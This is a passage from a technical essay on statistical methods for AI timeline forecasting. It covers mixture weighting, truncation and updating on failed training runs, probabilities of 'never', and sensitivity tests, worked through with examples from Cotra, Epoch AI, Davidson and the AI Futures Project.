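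Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much less time each doubling of the horizon takes than the one before. METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa expects uplift to give much tighter intervals, but estimates of current uplift also differ a lot. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's employees reported 4. In the three-parameter uplift model, with Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the wait is 44 months at an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months at an uplift of 4. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post made the more basic objection that making programmers faster doesn't show that AI can work without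 them. One reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift still indicates how much is left.

Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely tied to coding ability. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolated revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At that stage, the forecasters considered revenue only in their overall judgement, because it was unclear what level would correspond to the milestone. The August version ties revenue to capability instead of time, so a slowdown in data centre construction also slows revenue growth. But a company can still earn more without improving its models by devoting a larger share of its computers to customers.

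Each forecaster chose their own weights. The group gave the most weight to uplift, because the level needed for an automated coder is clearer for uplift than for the other two, and because the growth of uplift minus one is closer to exponential than that of the time horizon. Kokotajlo's weight on uplift was 49.9%, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted under the post. That method alone gave Kokotajlo a median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

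The final forecasts, which assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, also include each person's adjustments to the model's output:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

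Halstead thought the model was too confident about when an automated coder would arrive, and cut its probability from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035. Adding a hypothesis to the mixture that the model is wrong and the milestone comes after January 2035, with an eighth of the weight, would have almost the same effect, producing 61% and 79%.

### When the hypotheses agree

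The three methods gave similar dates, so the weights mattered little. Kokotajlo treated the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. Mixing the distributions doesn't add this confidence, because a mixture's variance is never smaller than the weighted average of its components' variances. For example, a mixture of three identical distributions has the same variance as each of them.

Combining the methods can justify extra confidence only if they are treated as separate measurements of one quantity. If three measurements have the same standard deviation and independent errors, their average has a standard deviation 42% smaller than that of any one measurement. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%. The errors here are probably highly correlated, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods feed into the same model of how AI speeds up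 its own development.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's October assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the fault lay in the structure the three anchors shared, weighting them differently could not have allowed for so large a speed-up.

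For the November forecasts, the group made several simpler extrapolations alongside the main model, based on, for example, the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Most of them predicted an AI that can replace a company's human researchers by late 2027 or mid-2028. These simpler models have their own flaws, but they test the main model better than adding a fourth anchor to it would.

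### Setting the weights

A weight is the probability that a hypothesis is right, which is hard to judge for six hypotheses at once. Cotra made this easier by ordering the hypotheses by how much compute they require and estimating cumulative probabilities. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute is right, and an 80% chance that the long horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute is right, which leaves 10% for evolution. She gave the three hypotheses that require the least compute 35% in total and the medium horizon hypothesis 30%. Subtracting these from 80% leaves 15% for the long horizon hypothesis.

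Evidence can raise or lower the weight on a hypothesis. Under Cotra's usual assumptions, training a model to pick up new video games as fast as a person would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. Under the genome hypothesis, it would have cost a little over $2 million. Researchers had tried to build such models without much success, which Cotra counted as substantial evidence against the genome hypothesis.

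Like the principle of indifference, equal weights give results that depend on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. With equal weights on Cotra's six hypotheses, the three horizon bands would get half of the probability. The number of bands is arbitrary, as Cotra acknowledges, and splitting the same range into nine would raise their share to three-quarters. It is safer to weight broad families first and then divide each family's weight among its versions. Cotra gives the three bands 65% in total, split into 20%, 30% and 15%, so the horizon has a peak in the middle, unlike a single log-uniform distribution.

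To test the weights, a modeller can try the most extreme set that an informed critic might defend. Cotra could see how someone might give the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less compute a combined weight of only a third instead of 80%, and the evolution hypothesis and those requiring less compute a combined 75% instead of 90%. Making both changes, and scaling down the weights on the lower-compute hypotheses in proportion, reduces the chance of a requirement below 10^33 FLOP from 35% to 16% in the wide version of the stand-in. This 19-point drop is far larger than the 3-point change from swapping two weights.

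### Hypotheses that can both be true

The hypotheses weighted in a mixture must be mutually exclusive. "Short-horizon training would work" and "long-horizon training would work" can both be true, in which case only the one that needs less compute determines the requirement. Cotra avoided this problem by defining each weight as the probability that the *minimum* requirement is distributed as that hypothesis predicts.

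Modellers who estimate each route's chance of working need a different calculation. Suppose one route would need 10^28 FLOP, another would need 10^36, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. The requirement is then 10^28 FLOP with probability 50% and 10^36 with probability 25%, and there is a 25% chance that neither route works. Using the two 50% figures as mixture weights would double the probability of 10^36 and leave out the possibility that neither route works.

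A modeller can also count the same doubt twice by widening each hypothesis's distribution in case its central estimate is badly wrong, then adding a broad catch-all hypothesis for the same reason. The width of each distribution should describe only the uncertainty that would remain if its hypothesis were true.

### Is the gap between the peaks real?

The mixture of theories centred on 10^28 and 10^36 FLOP has a gap in the middle, which may reflect a real belief that intermediate values are unlikely or just overconfidence about each theory. If each theory has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, 2% of the probability lies between 10^30 and 10^34 FLOP. That share rises to 16% with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude and 24% with 4, by which point the gap has disappeared. In general, two equally weighted normal curves with the same standard deviation merge into a single peak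 once that standard deviation is at least half the distance between their centres.

A modeller can check whether a gap between two hypotheses is justified by imagining that the true value turned out to be 10^32 FLOP and trying to explain why. If AI could combine efficient learning with a modest amount of evolution-like search, intermediate requirements are plausible and the modeller should fill the gap. One way is to add a third hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly, on a log scale, from 10^26 to 10^38 FLOP. Giving it a weight of 20% and scaling the other two weights down raises the probability between 10^30 and 10^34 FLOP from 2% to 8%.

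Gaps between a mixture's peaks are easier to justify when the input depends on a yes-or-no event. If a government might ban training runs above a certain size, growth in training compute could continue at about its present rate or nearly stop, and few forecasters would expect it to settle halfway.

The median is a poor summary of a mixture when there is a real gap between the hypotheses. If the weight on 10^28 is 55%, the mixture's median is 10^29.3 FLOP, and if it is 45%, the median is 10^34.7 FLOP. With tenfold growth a year, changing one weight by 10 percentage points moves the median date by more than five years, even though most other probabilities hardly change. Publishing the forecast under each hypothesis, along with its weight, is more useful for a mixture like this because readers who disagree about the weights can substitute their own.

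## Setting bounds, updating on the present and allowing for "never"

A fitted distribution or a mixture usually includes values the forecaster doesn't believe. Some draws put the milestone in the past, and others exceed a physical limit. Many models also turn every draw into a date, which excludes the possibility that the milestone never arrives. Modellers use four different operations to fix these problems. Each takes about one line of code, so it is easy to use the wrong one without noticing.

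### Four operations

Let f be the density of the input, F its cumulative probability and L a lower bound.

```
truncate      f*(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(L))  for x above L, and 0 below
pile up       x* = max(x, L)             so L itself gets probability F(L)
reweight      f*(x) = w(x)·f(x) / ∫ w(t)·f(t) dt
point mass    F*(x) = (1 − q)·F(x)       with probability q on "never"
```

Truncation discards the draws below the bound and scales up the probability of the rest. Piling up moves those draws to the bound instead. Reweighting multiplies the density at each value by a weight between 0 and 1, and truncation is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1. Adding a point mass moves the same fraction of probability from every value to a single outcome.

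In the running example, a forecaster's 80% interval for a compute requirement is 10^28 to 10^36 FLOP. Suppose training runs have now reached 10^29 FLOP without producing the milestone. Truncating the log-uniform distribution there leaves eight orders of magnitude with 12.5% probability each, so the next two get 25% in total. The truncated lognormal also gives those two 25%. But the distributions still disagree above 10^37 FLOP, where the log-uniform gives 0 and truncation raises the lognormal's probability from 5.5% to 6.6%.

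Piling up would instead put 17% of the lognormal's probability at exactly 10^29 FLOP, so the milestone would arrive immediately in about one simulation in six. This can happen by accident in the toy model, because a requirement below the largest existing training run gives a negative waiting time, and a program that counts arrivals at or before a given year will include those cases.

If the evidence shows that a value is false, the modeller should discard it. If the value could be true but another constraint applies at the bound, the modeller should move it to the bound. For example, a spending trend may describe the next five years correctly even if it would eventually exceed the world's output, so the program should keep the trend and cap the spending.

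Truncation also moves the quantiles. If the largest training run so far is 10^27 FLOP, truncating the lognormal there raises its 10th percentile from 10^28 to 10^28.8. If the expert knew about that run when stating 10^28, they had already accounted for it, and the modeller should refit the curve so that it matches the stated quantiles after truncation.

### What a failed run rules out

The bound and the requirement must refer to the same algorithms. If algorithms have become 100 times more efficient since the requirement's reference year, a run of 10^27 FLOP tests requirements up to 10^29 FLOP.

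Even then, a hard cut is a crude update. By Bayes' rule, the weight w(x) should be the probability of seeing no milestone so far if the requirement were x. A cut at 10^29 makes a requirement of 10^28.9 impossible and leaves 10^29.1 as plausible as before. But a run can fail because of poor data or a poor training method when a better run of the same size would have worked, and a company may take months to discover what a new model can do, which is a reason to leave some weight below the bound. It also makes sense to remove some weight above the bound, because if a slightly larger run would transform the economy, existing models should already be very valuable and companies should be rushing to pay for the larger run.

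Cotra relied on the second argument in 2020. The largest training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million, and companies could have spent far more if they had expected a large profit. Cotra gave requirements below 10^23 FLOP a weight of zero, left those above 10^27 FLOP unchanged, and interpolated in between on a logarithmic scale. The update removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% under the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5% under each of the others.

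Epoch AI used a more formal method in its 2023 model. It treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate rises with the size C of the largest training run. The requirement R is the size at which the expected wait is one year:

```
arrivals per year   = (C / R)^0.3
weight on R         = exp( −Σ years · (C / R)^0.3 )
```

The sum covers eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25, all without transformative AI. The exponent of 0.3 controls the smoothing, and a higher one would bring the update closer to a hard cut. The two methods give similar weights despite their different reasoning:

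| Requirement compared with 10^23 FLOP (Cotra) or 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI) | Cotra's weight | Epoch AI's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times smaller | 0 | 0.2% |
| Equal | 0 | 22% |
| 10 times larger | 25% | 46% |
| 100 times larger | 50% | 68% |
| 1,000 times larger | 75% | 82% |
| 10,000 times larger | 100% | 91% |

Epoch AI's simulation then counts transformative AI as achievable as soon as compute exceeds R, a stronger assumption than the one used for the update.

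The next table applies each treatment to the lognormal in the running example. Here, the weights in Cotra's method start at 10^29 instead of 10^23, and the evidence in Epoch AI's method is a single year at 10^29.

| Treatment | At or below 10^29 | 10^29 to 10^31 | Above 10^37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 21% | 5.5% |
| Truncation | 0 | 25% | 6.6% |
| Piling up | 17% | 21% | 5.5% |
| Cotra's weights | 0 | 9% | 8.8% |
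| Epoch AI's method | 3% | 17% | 7.4% |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the middle column is the chance that the requirement falls within the next two years of growth. Truncation nearly triples that chance compared with Cotra's weights. This update therefore deserves careful thought in near-term forecasts, and it matters more here than the choice between a log-uniform and a lognormal distribution.

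Cotra's weights suited 2020 better than they would a later year. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, training runs in the four orders of magnitude up to 10^27 FLOP would have cost up to $10 billion, so companies could easily have bought a larger run if they saw a reason to. Once the largest runs cost nearly as much as companies can raise, the absence of a much larger run is little evidence about whether one would work, so the weights should reach 100% sooner.

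In a mixture, the update should change the weights on the hypotheses as well as their shapes. Truncating each hypothesis without changing its weight would ignore evidence about which hypothesis is right. Each new weight is the old weight multiplied by the share of the hypothesis's probability that remains after the update, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. If two hypotheses start at 50% each, and one loses 30% of its probability while the other loses none, the weights become 41% and 59%.

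Cotra made the adjustment by judgement when setting the final weights, and described the update against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of 2. A loss of 30% is only a factor of 1.4. Undoing that loss would raise the hypothesis's weight from 5% to about 7%, so the low weight comes mostly from other evidence, such as that AI systems need many more examples than people do.

Forecasters can also update the model's output. Epoch AI's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025. Discarding the runs in which it arrived by then lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 from 57% to 52%. This is a stopgap, because it ignores how spending and algorithms have changed since 2023. Rerunning the model with current inputs accounts for those changes.

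### Ceilings

An upper bound on an input can rule out some outcomes before the simulation is run. In Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress before it reaches its limits, so the model cannot produce 30 years of progress in one year, however fast the initial speed-up. Forethought had lowered one part of this range from 14 orders of magnitude to 10, but restoring the higher figure would raise the upper bound only to 20 years.

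The ceiling also affects less extreme results. In 40% of runs, it leaves less than ten years of progress to be made, however fast progress is. The 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year comes entirely from the other 60% of runs, where the chance is 30%.

Forethought acknowledges that 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift. It also acknowledges that leaving out paradigm shifts and sudden stalls makes both tails too thin. The zero probability of 30 years in one is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding. A modeller who gives a paradigm shift a 5% chance can add it as a separate hypothesis, and the probability of 30 years in one can then be anything up to 5%.

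Epoch AI avoids a single ceiling on algorithmic progress by drawing a new one in each run, with a median of about 5 orders of magnitude and an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 12. It also makes each ceiling gradual. If v is the value without a limit and l is the limit, the program uses

```
capped value = l · (1 − e^(−v/l))
```

When v equals the limit l, the result is 63% of l, and when v is three times l, it is 95%. Unlike taking the smaller of v and l, this method slows growth before it reaches the limit. The two methods differ by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude for algorithmic progress, but for spending, the gradual slowdown can remove more than a third of the budget.

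In 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used maximum and minimum lengths to concentrate probability at both ends of a distribution for the length of takeoff, the time from an automated coder to an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's model left out AI's effect on hardware research and chip production, and Halstead thought this effect would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Each simulation therefore drew a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown bottlenecks that take time however capable the AI is.

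A simulation with an eight-year takeoff keeps it half the time, and otherwise has an equal chance of five years or two. A one-month takeoff becomes six months a quarter of the time. In general:

| Event | Probability after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Takeoff shorter than six months | 3/4 of the model's figure |
| Longer than two years | 3/4 |
| Longer than five years | 1/2 |
| Longer than ten years, or never complete | 1/4 |

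Moving the draws makes more sense here than truncating them. A simulation that leaves out hardware can still be right about slow software progress, and discarding it would remove that assumption from the rest of the forecast. The method leaves artificial lumps of probability at exactly six months and two, five and ten years. These matter little unless someone asks about a date next to one of them, and a continuous distribution for the maximum would remove most of them.

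Halstead then reweighted all the simulations to match his own distribution for the automated coder's arrival, so his forecast combines piling up with reweighting.

### Soft upper bounds

Some upper bounds come from a method that should work, rather than from a physical limit. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses scaling laws to estimate how much training a model would need to imitate human work so well that a trained expert could not tell the difference over a long stretch of output. The estimate is an upper bound because someone might find a way to automate the same work with less training. Epoch AI, whose Direct Approach builds on this method, calls the bound soft because it holds only with reasonable confidence and for given parameter values.

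To turn the distribution of bounds into a distribution of requirements, Epoch AI moved every value closer to 10^25 FLOP:

```
new exponent = 25 + (5/7) · (old exponent − 25)
```

A bound of 10^32 FLOP becomes a requirement of 10^30, and 10^39 becomes 10^35. This changes the values but not their probabilities, so it is not one of the four operations. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if current methods remain dominant. The size of the shift fits that view, but Epoch AI gave no derivation of 5/7. The formula also assumes that the reduction factor grows with the bound. A modeller could make this assumption easier to criticise by giving the factor its own distribution and dividing the bound by it.

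Firm upper bounds can cause a different problem, because truncation may reassign the removed probability to the wrong values. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new training method will work, in which case the requirement is below 10^30 FLOP, 50% to a requirement between 10^30 and 10^37 using existing methods, and 30% to a higher one. New evidence then shows that existing methods would succeed with 10^37 FLOP. Truncating at 10^37 and rescaling raises the chance of a requirement below 10^30 from 20% to 29%. But if the evidence has no bearing on the new method, that chance should stay at 20%, and the whole 30% should move to the middle range. Truncation is correct only if the evidence is equally probable under every remaining value.

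### Evolution as an upper bound

The most ambitious upper bound on the compute requirement is the computation that evolution used. Cotra estimated this at 10^41 FLOP by multiplying about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP per second per animal, roughly what a nematode worm's nervous system performs. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to do so with the same amount of computation. Holden Karnofsky used the estimate this way on his blog Cold Takes, arguing that compute would probably become plentiful this century even by quite conservative standards.

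Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the main objections. Several critics pointed out that Cotra counted only the animals' neurons, but evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in. The size of the correction depends on how detailed the simulated world must be. One estimate adds 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more and leaves the total at about 10^41, while a molecular simulation of the whole Earth would take about 10^60.

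Another approach starts with the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Converting it to computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency gives about 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt considered that limit unrealistic. Using the efficiency of the human brain, they got 6 × 10^40, and using that of the whole body, 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. These numbers are upper bounds on the information processing that could have happened on Earth, not on the computation needed to simulate the Earth on a computer. Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics often fail to separate those two questions.

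Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already made a wider estimate. They calculated that simulating 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on the detail of each neuron, or 10^38.5 to 10^51.5 FLOP in total. (Their stated inputs seem to imply a lower end about a thousand times higher.) They thought engineers could reduce this total by many orders of magnitude, because natural selection mostly acted on traits other than intelligence, but they could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

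They also raised the deeper objection that every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, even if it fails on almost all others. If Earth was extremely lucky, repeating its history would probably not produce intelligence again, and 10^41 FLOP would not be an upper bound. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the strength of this objection depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. The evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be very hard to evolve.

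*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion started by Ege Erdil, includes a rough calculation of how much anthropic selection could raise the bound. If intelligence requires N improbable steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all in a short time T is proportional to T^N, so a planet with ten times as long has 10^N times the chance. If Earth's chance was about 1 in 10^20, making success likely would take about 10^(20/N) times as long. With ten hard steps, the bound rises by only 2 orders of magnitude, to 10^43 FLOP. With two steps it rises by 10 orders of magnitude, and with one by 20. The correction is small only if there were many hard steps, and nobody knows how many there were.

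These objections make 10^41 FLOP a poor place to truncate a distribution. They affect the probability that the requirement stays out of reach for the rest of the century, but they hardly change near-term forecasts. In the earlier stand-in for Cotra's mixture, with wide hypotheses, the chance of a requirement below 10^33 FLOP was 35%, and the evolution hypothesis contributed only 0.2 percentage points of that.

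### What "never" can mean

Cotra gave a 10% chance that the requirement was higher than any of the anchors predicted. Cotra thought 25% was also defensible, but not 50%. The 10% applies to training with 2020 methods, so it doesn't by itself imply that transformative AI will never arrive. In the forecast, Cotra made the "somewhat conservative" assumption that in these cases it would not arrive this century.

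The label "never" can cover at least three different outcomes. The milestone may never happen, for example because of a permanent ban or human extinction. It may happen after the last year the model simulates. Or it may happen by a route the model leaves out, possibly quite soon. If a program returns "infinity" in all three cases, users can't tell them apart.

Only the first outcome needs a permanent point mass. For the second, the modeller can run the simulation for longer or report the probability as "after 2100". The third needs its own distribution of dates. If half of Cotra's 10% belonged to routes that succeed this century, the chance of arrival by 2100 would rise by 5 percentage points.

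The possibility of "never" has become more important to long forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most of the discussion now covers dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail. A separate hypothesis represents their view better than a long tail on a growth rate does. Forecasts also depend on the conditions attached to them; the AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts, for example, deliberately exclude the possibility of a ban.

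Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled its forecast so that all the probability fell before 2100. The published curve therefore showed when transformative AI would arrive if it arrived this century. The later figures, without this scaling, are 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Dividing by 0.91 to restore the scaling would raise the 2050 figure to 93% and move the 90th percentile from 2084 to before 2050. Two forecasts can therefore look decades apart only because one excludes the runs in which transformative AI hadn't arrived by the end date.

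### Medians and means with a point mass

If Q is the quantile function without the point mass and q is the probability of "never", the new quantiles are

```
Q*(p) = Q( p / (1 − q) )    if p is below 1 − q
Q*(p) = never               if p is above 1 − q
```

With a 10% chance of "never", the overall median is the 55.6th percentile of the remaining distribution. The next table uses the lognormal truncated at 10^29 FLOP and assumes effective compute grows tenfold a year.

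| Probability of "never" | Median wait | 90th percentile | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% | 3.8 years | 8.3 years | infinite |
| 10% | 4.0 years | at the edge of "never" | infinite |
| 30% | 5.2 years | never | infinite |
| 60% | never | never | infinite |

A small point mass on "never" hardly moves the median, but it can leave an 80% interval with no upper end, and it makes the mean useless. Some programs store "never" as a distant year such as 9999, and the mean then depends on that arbitrary number. If 90% of runs average 2040 and the rest are stored as 9999, the mean is 2836. It is clearer to publish the probability of "never" alongside the median of the runs in which the milestone arrives.

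The point mass should also grow as larger training runs fail to produce the milestone, because "never" predicts every failure:

```
updated q = q / ( q + (1 − q) · (1 − F(L)) )
```

Suppose a forecaster starts with 10% on "never" and spreads the rest log-uniformly from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP. If training runs reach 10^29 FLOP without achieving the milestone, the probability of "never" rises to 12%. It rises to 22% at 10^33 and 53% at 10^36, which leaves a 47% chance of success between 10^36 and 10^37. Without the initial 10% on "never", the forecaster would still be certain at 10^36 that the milestone would be achieved by 10^37.

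## Testing how much the choice of distribution changes the forecast

The modeller has now chosen a scale, a distribution family and bounds for each input, and another careful modeller could have made each choice differently. Most of these choices will barely affect the forecast. To find the ones that matter, the modeller has to vary the choices and rerun the model.

### Changing the family, then the interval

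The simplest test is to replace one distribution family with another that matches the same stated quantiles. In the running example, the 80% interval for the compute requirement is 10^28 to 10^36 FLOP, and the modeller truncates each distribution at 10^29. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The first three rows of the table use different families, and the other rows use the lognormal with different intervals.

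| Family and 80% interval (powers of ten) | Median wait | Within two years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 28 to 36 | 4.0 years | 25% | 0 |
| Lognormal, 28 to 36 | 3.7 years | 25% | 6.6% |
| Log-Laplace, 28 to 36 | 3.4 years | 22% | 7.9% |
| Lognormal, 29 to 35 | 3.3 years | 26% | 1.8% |
| Lognormal, 27 to 37 | 4.1 years | 23% | 13% |
| Lognormal, 28 to 38 | 4.8 years | 18% | 18% |

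The three families had the same median before truncation. Removing values below 10^29 cuts 20% of the probability from the log-uniform, 17% from the lognormal and 15% from the log-Laplace. The log-uniform loses the most and has the least probability near the original median, so its median moves furthest.

Changing the distribution family moves the median wait by at most 0.6 years and, as before, matters most in the tail. Moving both ends of the interval inwards or outwards by one order of magnitude affects the median slightly more, and few forecasters know their 10th percentile to within an order of magnitude. Raising only the upper end, from 10^36 to 10^38, adds 1.1 years to the median and nearly triples the chance of a wait longer than eight years. Slowing growth to half an order of magnitude a year has a larger effect still, doubling every wait and raising the lognormal's median from 3.7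 years to 7.3.

Using the same random probabilities in each distribution family's quantile formula helps ensure that differences between the results come from the families rather than from sampling noise.

The same test works on a current model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether recent trends are fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that Forethought also modelled. In Tadepalli's model, this takes two things. AI has to become efficient enough at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The first condition is

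```
efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research input
                   = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, which must exceed 1
```

Both growth rates are in natural-log units per year. Tadepalli gives efficiency growth a lognormal distribution with a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 2.02, and the condition holds in 56% of draws. Replacing the lognormal with a log-uniform that has the same 95% interval lowers this to 54%. The lognormal's median, 0.92, is pooled from four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Tadepalli considers the highest estimate the most relevant because it measures the cost of running AI rather than training it. Using that estimate as the median, with the same spread, raises the share of draws in which the condition holds from 56% to 76%. The decision to pool the estimates therefore affects this forecast more than the choice between these two distributions.

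### Evidence from risk analysis

Health risk researchers ran tests like these in the 1990s. In *On the Effect of Probability Distributions of Input Variables*, Hamed and Bedient (1997) switched the inputs between normal, lognormal and uniform distributions in a model of cancer risk from soil contaminated with benzene. This had a moderate effect on the probability of exceeding the median of the original risk distribution, and a much greater effect on the probability of exceeding its 95th percentile. The inputs' ranking by influence stayed the same.

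*Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments* (Haas 1997) compared the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and inverse Gaussian distributions. Their upper tails differed less when the standard deviation was smaller than the mean. A lognormal meets this condition when the upper end of its 80% interval is less than about 8 times the lower end. The range of 2.5 to 9 months for a doubling time is narrow enough, but the range of 0.5 to 18 months in the AI 2027 forecast is too wide, as are the ranges for almost all compute requirements. For the wider distributions, Haas found that reliably telling the families apart takes more than 200 observations.

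The choice of distribution family can also affect the result more than whether the inputs are correlated. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, reached this conclusion by adding, multiplying and dividing pairs of variables from four families. I would hesitate to apply it to a model with many inputs, because the effect of correlation grows with the number of inputs. If two quantities with equal spreads have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their sum is 22% larger than if they were independent. With ten such quantities, it is 135% larger.

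These three studies cover particular models and distribution families, so they don't show how often the choice matters in general. Like the running example, their results suggest checking the tails for differences.

### What the inputs imply together

Inputs that each look reasonable can imply something absurd when combined. The easiest implication to check is the share of runs in which the milestone has already happened.

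Suppose the forecaster's interval of 10^28 to 10^36 FLOP refers to older algorithms, and the largest training run so far has used 10^27 FLOP. Before any truncation, the lognormal gives a 5.5% chance that the requirement is below 10^27. If we add a gain from better algorithms since then, with an 80% interval of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, the milestone should already have happened in 18% of simulations, although neither distribution looks wrong.

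Discarding those runs raises the mean requirement by 0.95 orders of magnitude but lowers the mean algorithmic gain by only 0.06, because the requirement has the wider distribution. A modeller should therefore check each input again after discarding runs and publish the distributions that remain.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known use of such a check. It models the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The "effective FLOP gap" is the factor by which training compute has to grow to get from the first to the second. Davidson's best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. The model simulates how fast growth in spending, hardware and software closes this gap, including the effect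 of AI's own contribution to research.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations. The compute requirement for full automation came from Cotra's mixture, with two changes: it was one order of magnitude higher, because full automation is a harder milestone, and the chance of needing more compute than evolution was 4% instead of 10%. The median was about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Every other input had a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, and the program drew from a mixture:

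```
50%   log-uniform from the conservative value to the best guess
50%   log-uniform from the best guess to the aggressive value
```

This makes the best guess the median even when it isn't halfway between the ends of the range, which a single log-uniform can't do, but it never produces a value outside the range. Davidson also suspected that the correlations between inputs were too strong, which would make extreme results too common, and noted that the hard limits on the inputs have the opposite effect.

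Some draws combined a low compute requirement for full automation with a wide gap between that requirement and the compute needed to automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If full automation takes 10^28 FLOP and the gap is 6 orders of magnitude, AI could automate 20% of tasks after a training run of 10^22 FLOP, but the largest run by then had used about 3 × 10^24. Davidson's program therefore redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened the median takeoff from about 5 years to 4. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened it further, to about 3 years.

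The program didn't change the compute requirement when it redrew the other inputs, because Cotra had already updated that distribution to account for the absence of transformative AI. This avoided counting the same evidence twice, but it meant that the whole correction had to come from changes to the gap and the other inputs.

Full automation arrived before 2100 in 89% of the runs, and the median date was 2043. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2034 and the 90th percentile moved from after 2100 to 2055. No plausible change of distribution family would have moved the dates that much.

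A check like this also needs new thresholds as AI improves. AI companies now report that AI speeds up their own research, so a modeller repeating the check today would probably want to reject runs in which AI can do almost none of that research.

Tadepalli's inputs are also worth checking in combination. In the model, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates the same fraction of the research tasks that still need people. With the baseline values, that fraction is 60% and the horizon doubles every 131 days, so the human-only share of tasks shrinks by 92% a year. In Kwa's simplified model, AI could automate 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, leaving 50% to 75% for people. At Tadepalli's rate, the human-only share could have been 50% in January only if it was 100% about three months earlier.

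This suggests that the rate is too high or only recently began to apply. It isn't a contradiction, because the two models define automation differently and Tadepalli's assumption applies only above some minimum task length. The conclusion has some room for error, because at baseline the condition on automating new tasks would still hold until the rate was about 70% lower.

### Bounds that need no family

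Testing three families covers only three of the infinitely many distributions that match the stated quantiles. A probability box, or p-box, covers all of them by giving a lower and an upper limit for the cumulative probability at each value. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) explains that these limits move closer together as the modeller adds information and meet when the distribution is fully known.

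In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya recommended p-boxes to risk analysts who would otherwise have to pick a default distribution without evidence. If an analyst knows only a minimum and a maximum, the cumulative distribution could be any rising curve in the rectangle between them. The uniform distribution is the rectangle's diagonal, and the analyst has no evidence for preferring it to the other curves. Each percentile the analyst knows fixes one point on the curve.

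In the running example, the forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 10^28, 10^32 and 10^36 FLOP:

| Value in FLOP | Possible cumulative probability |
|---|---|
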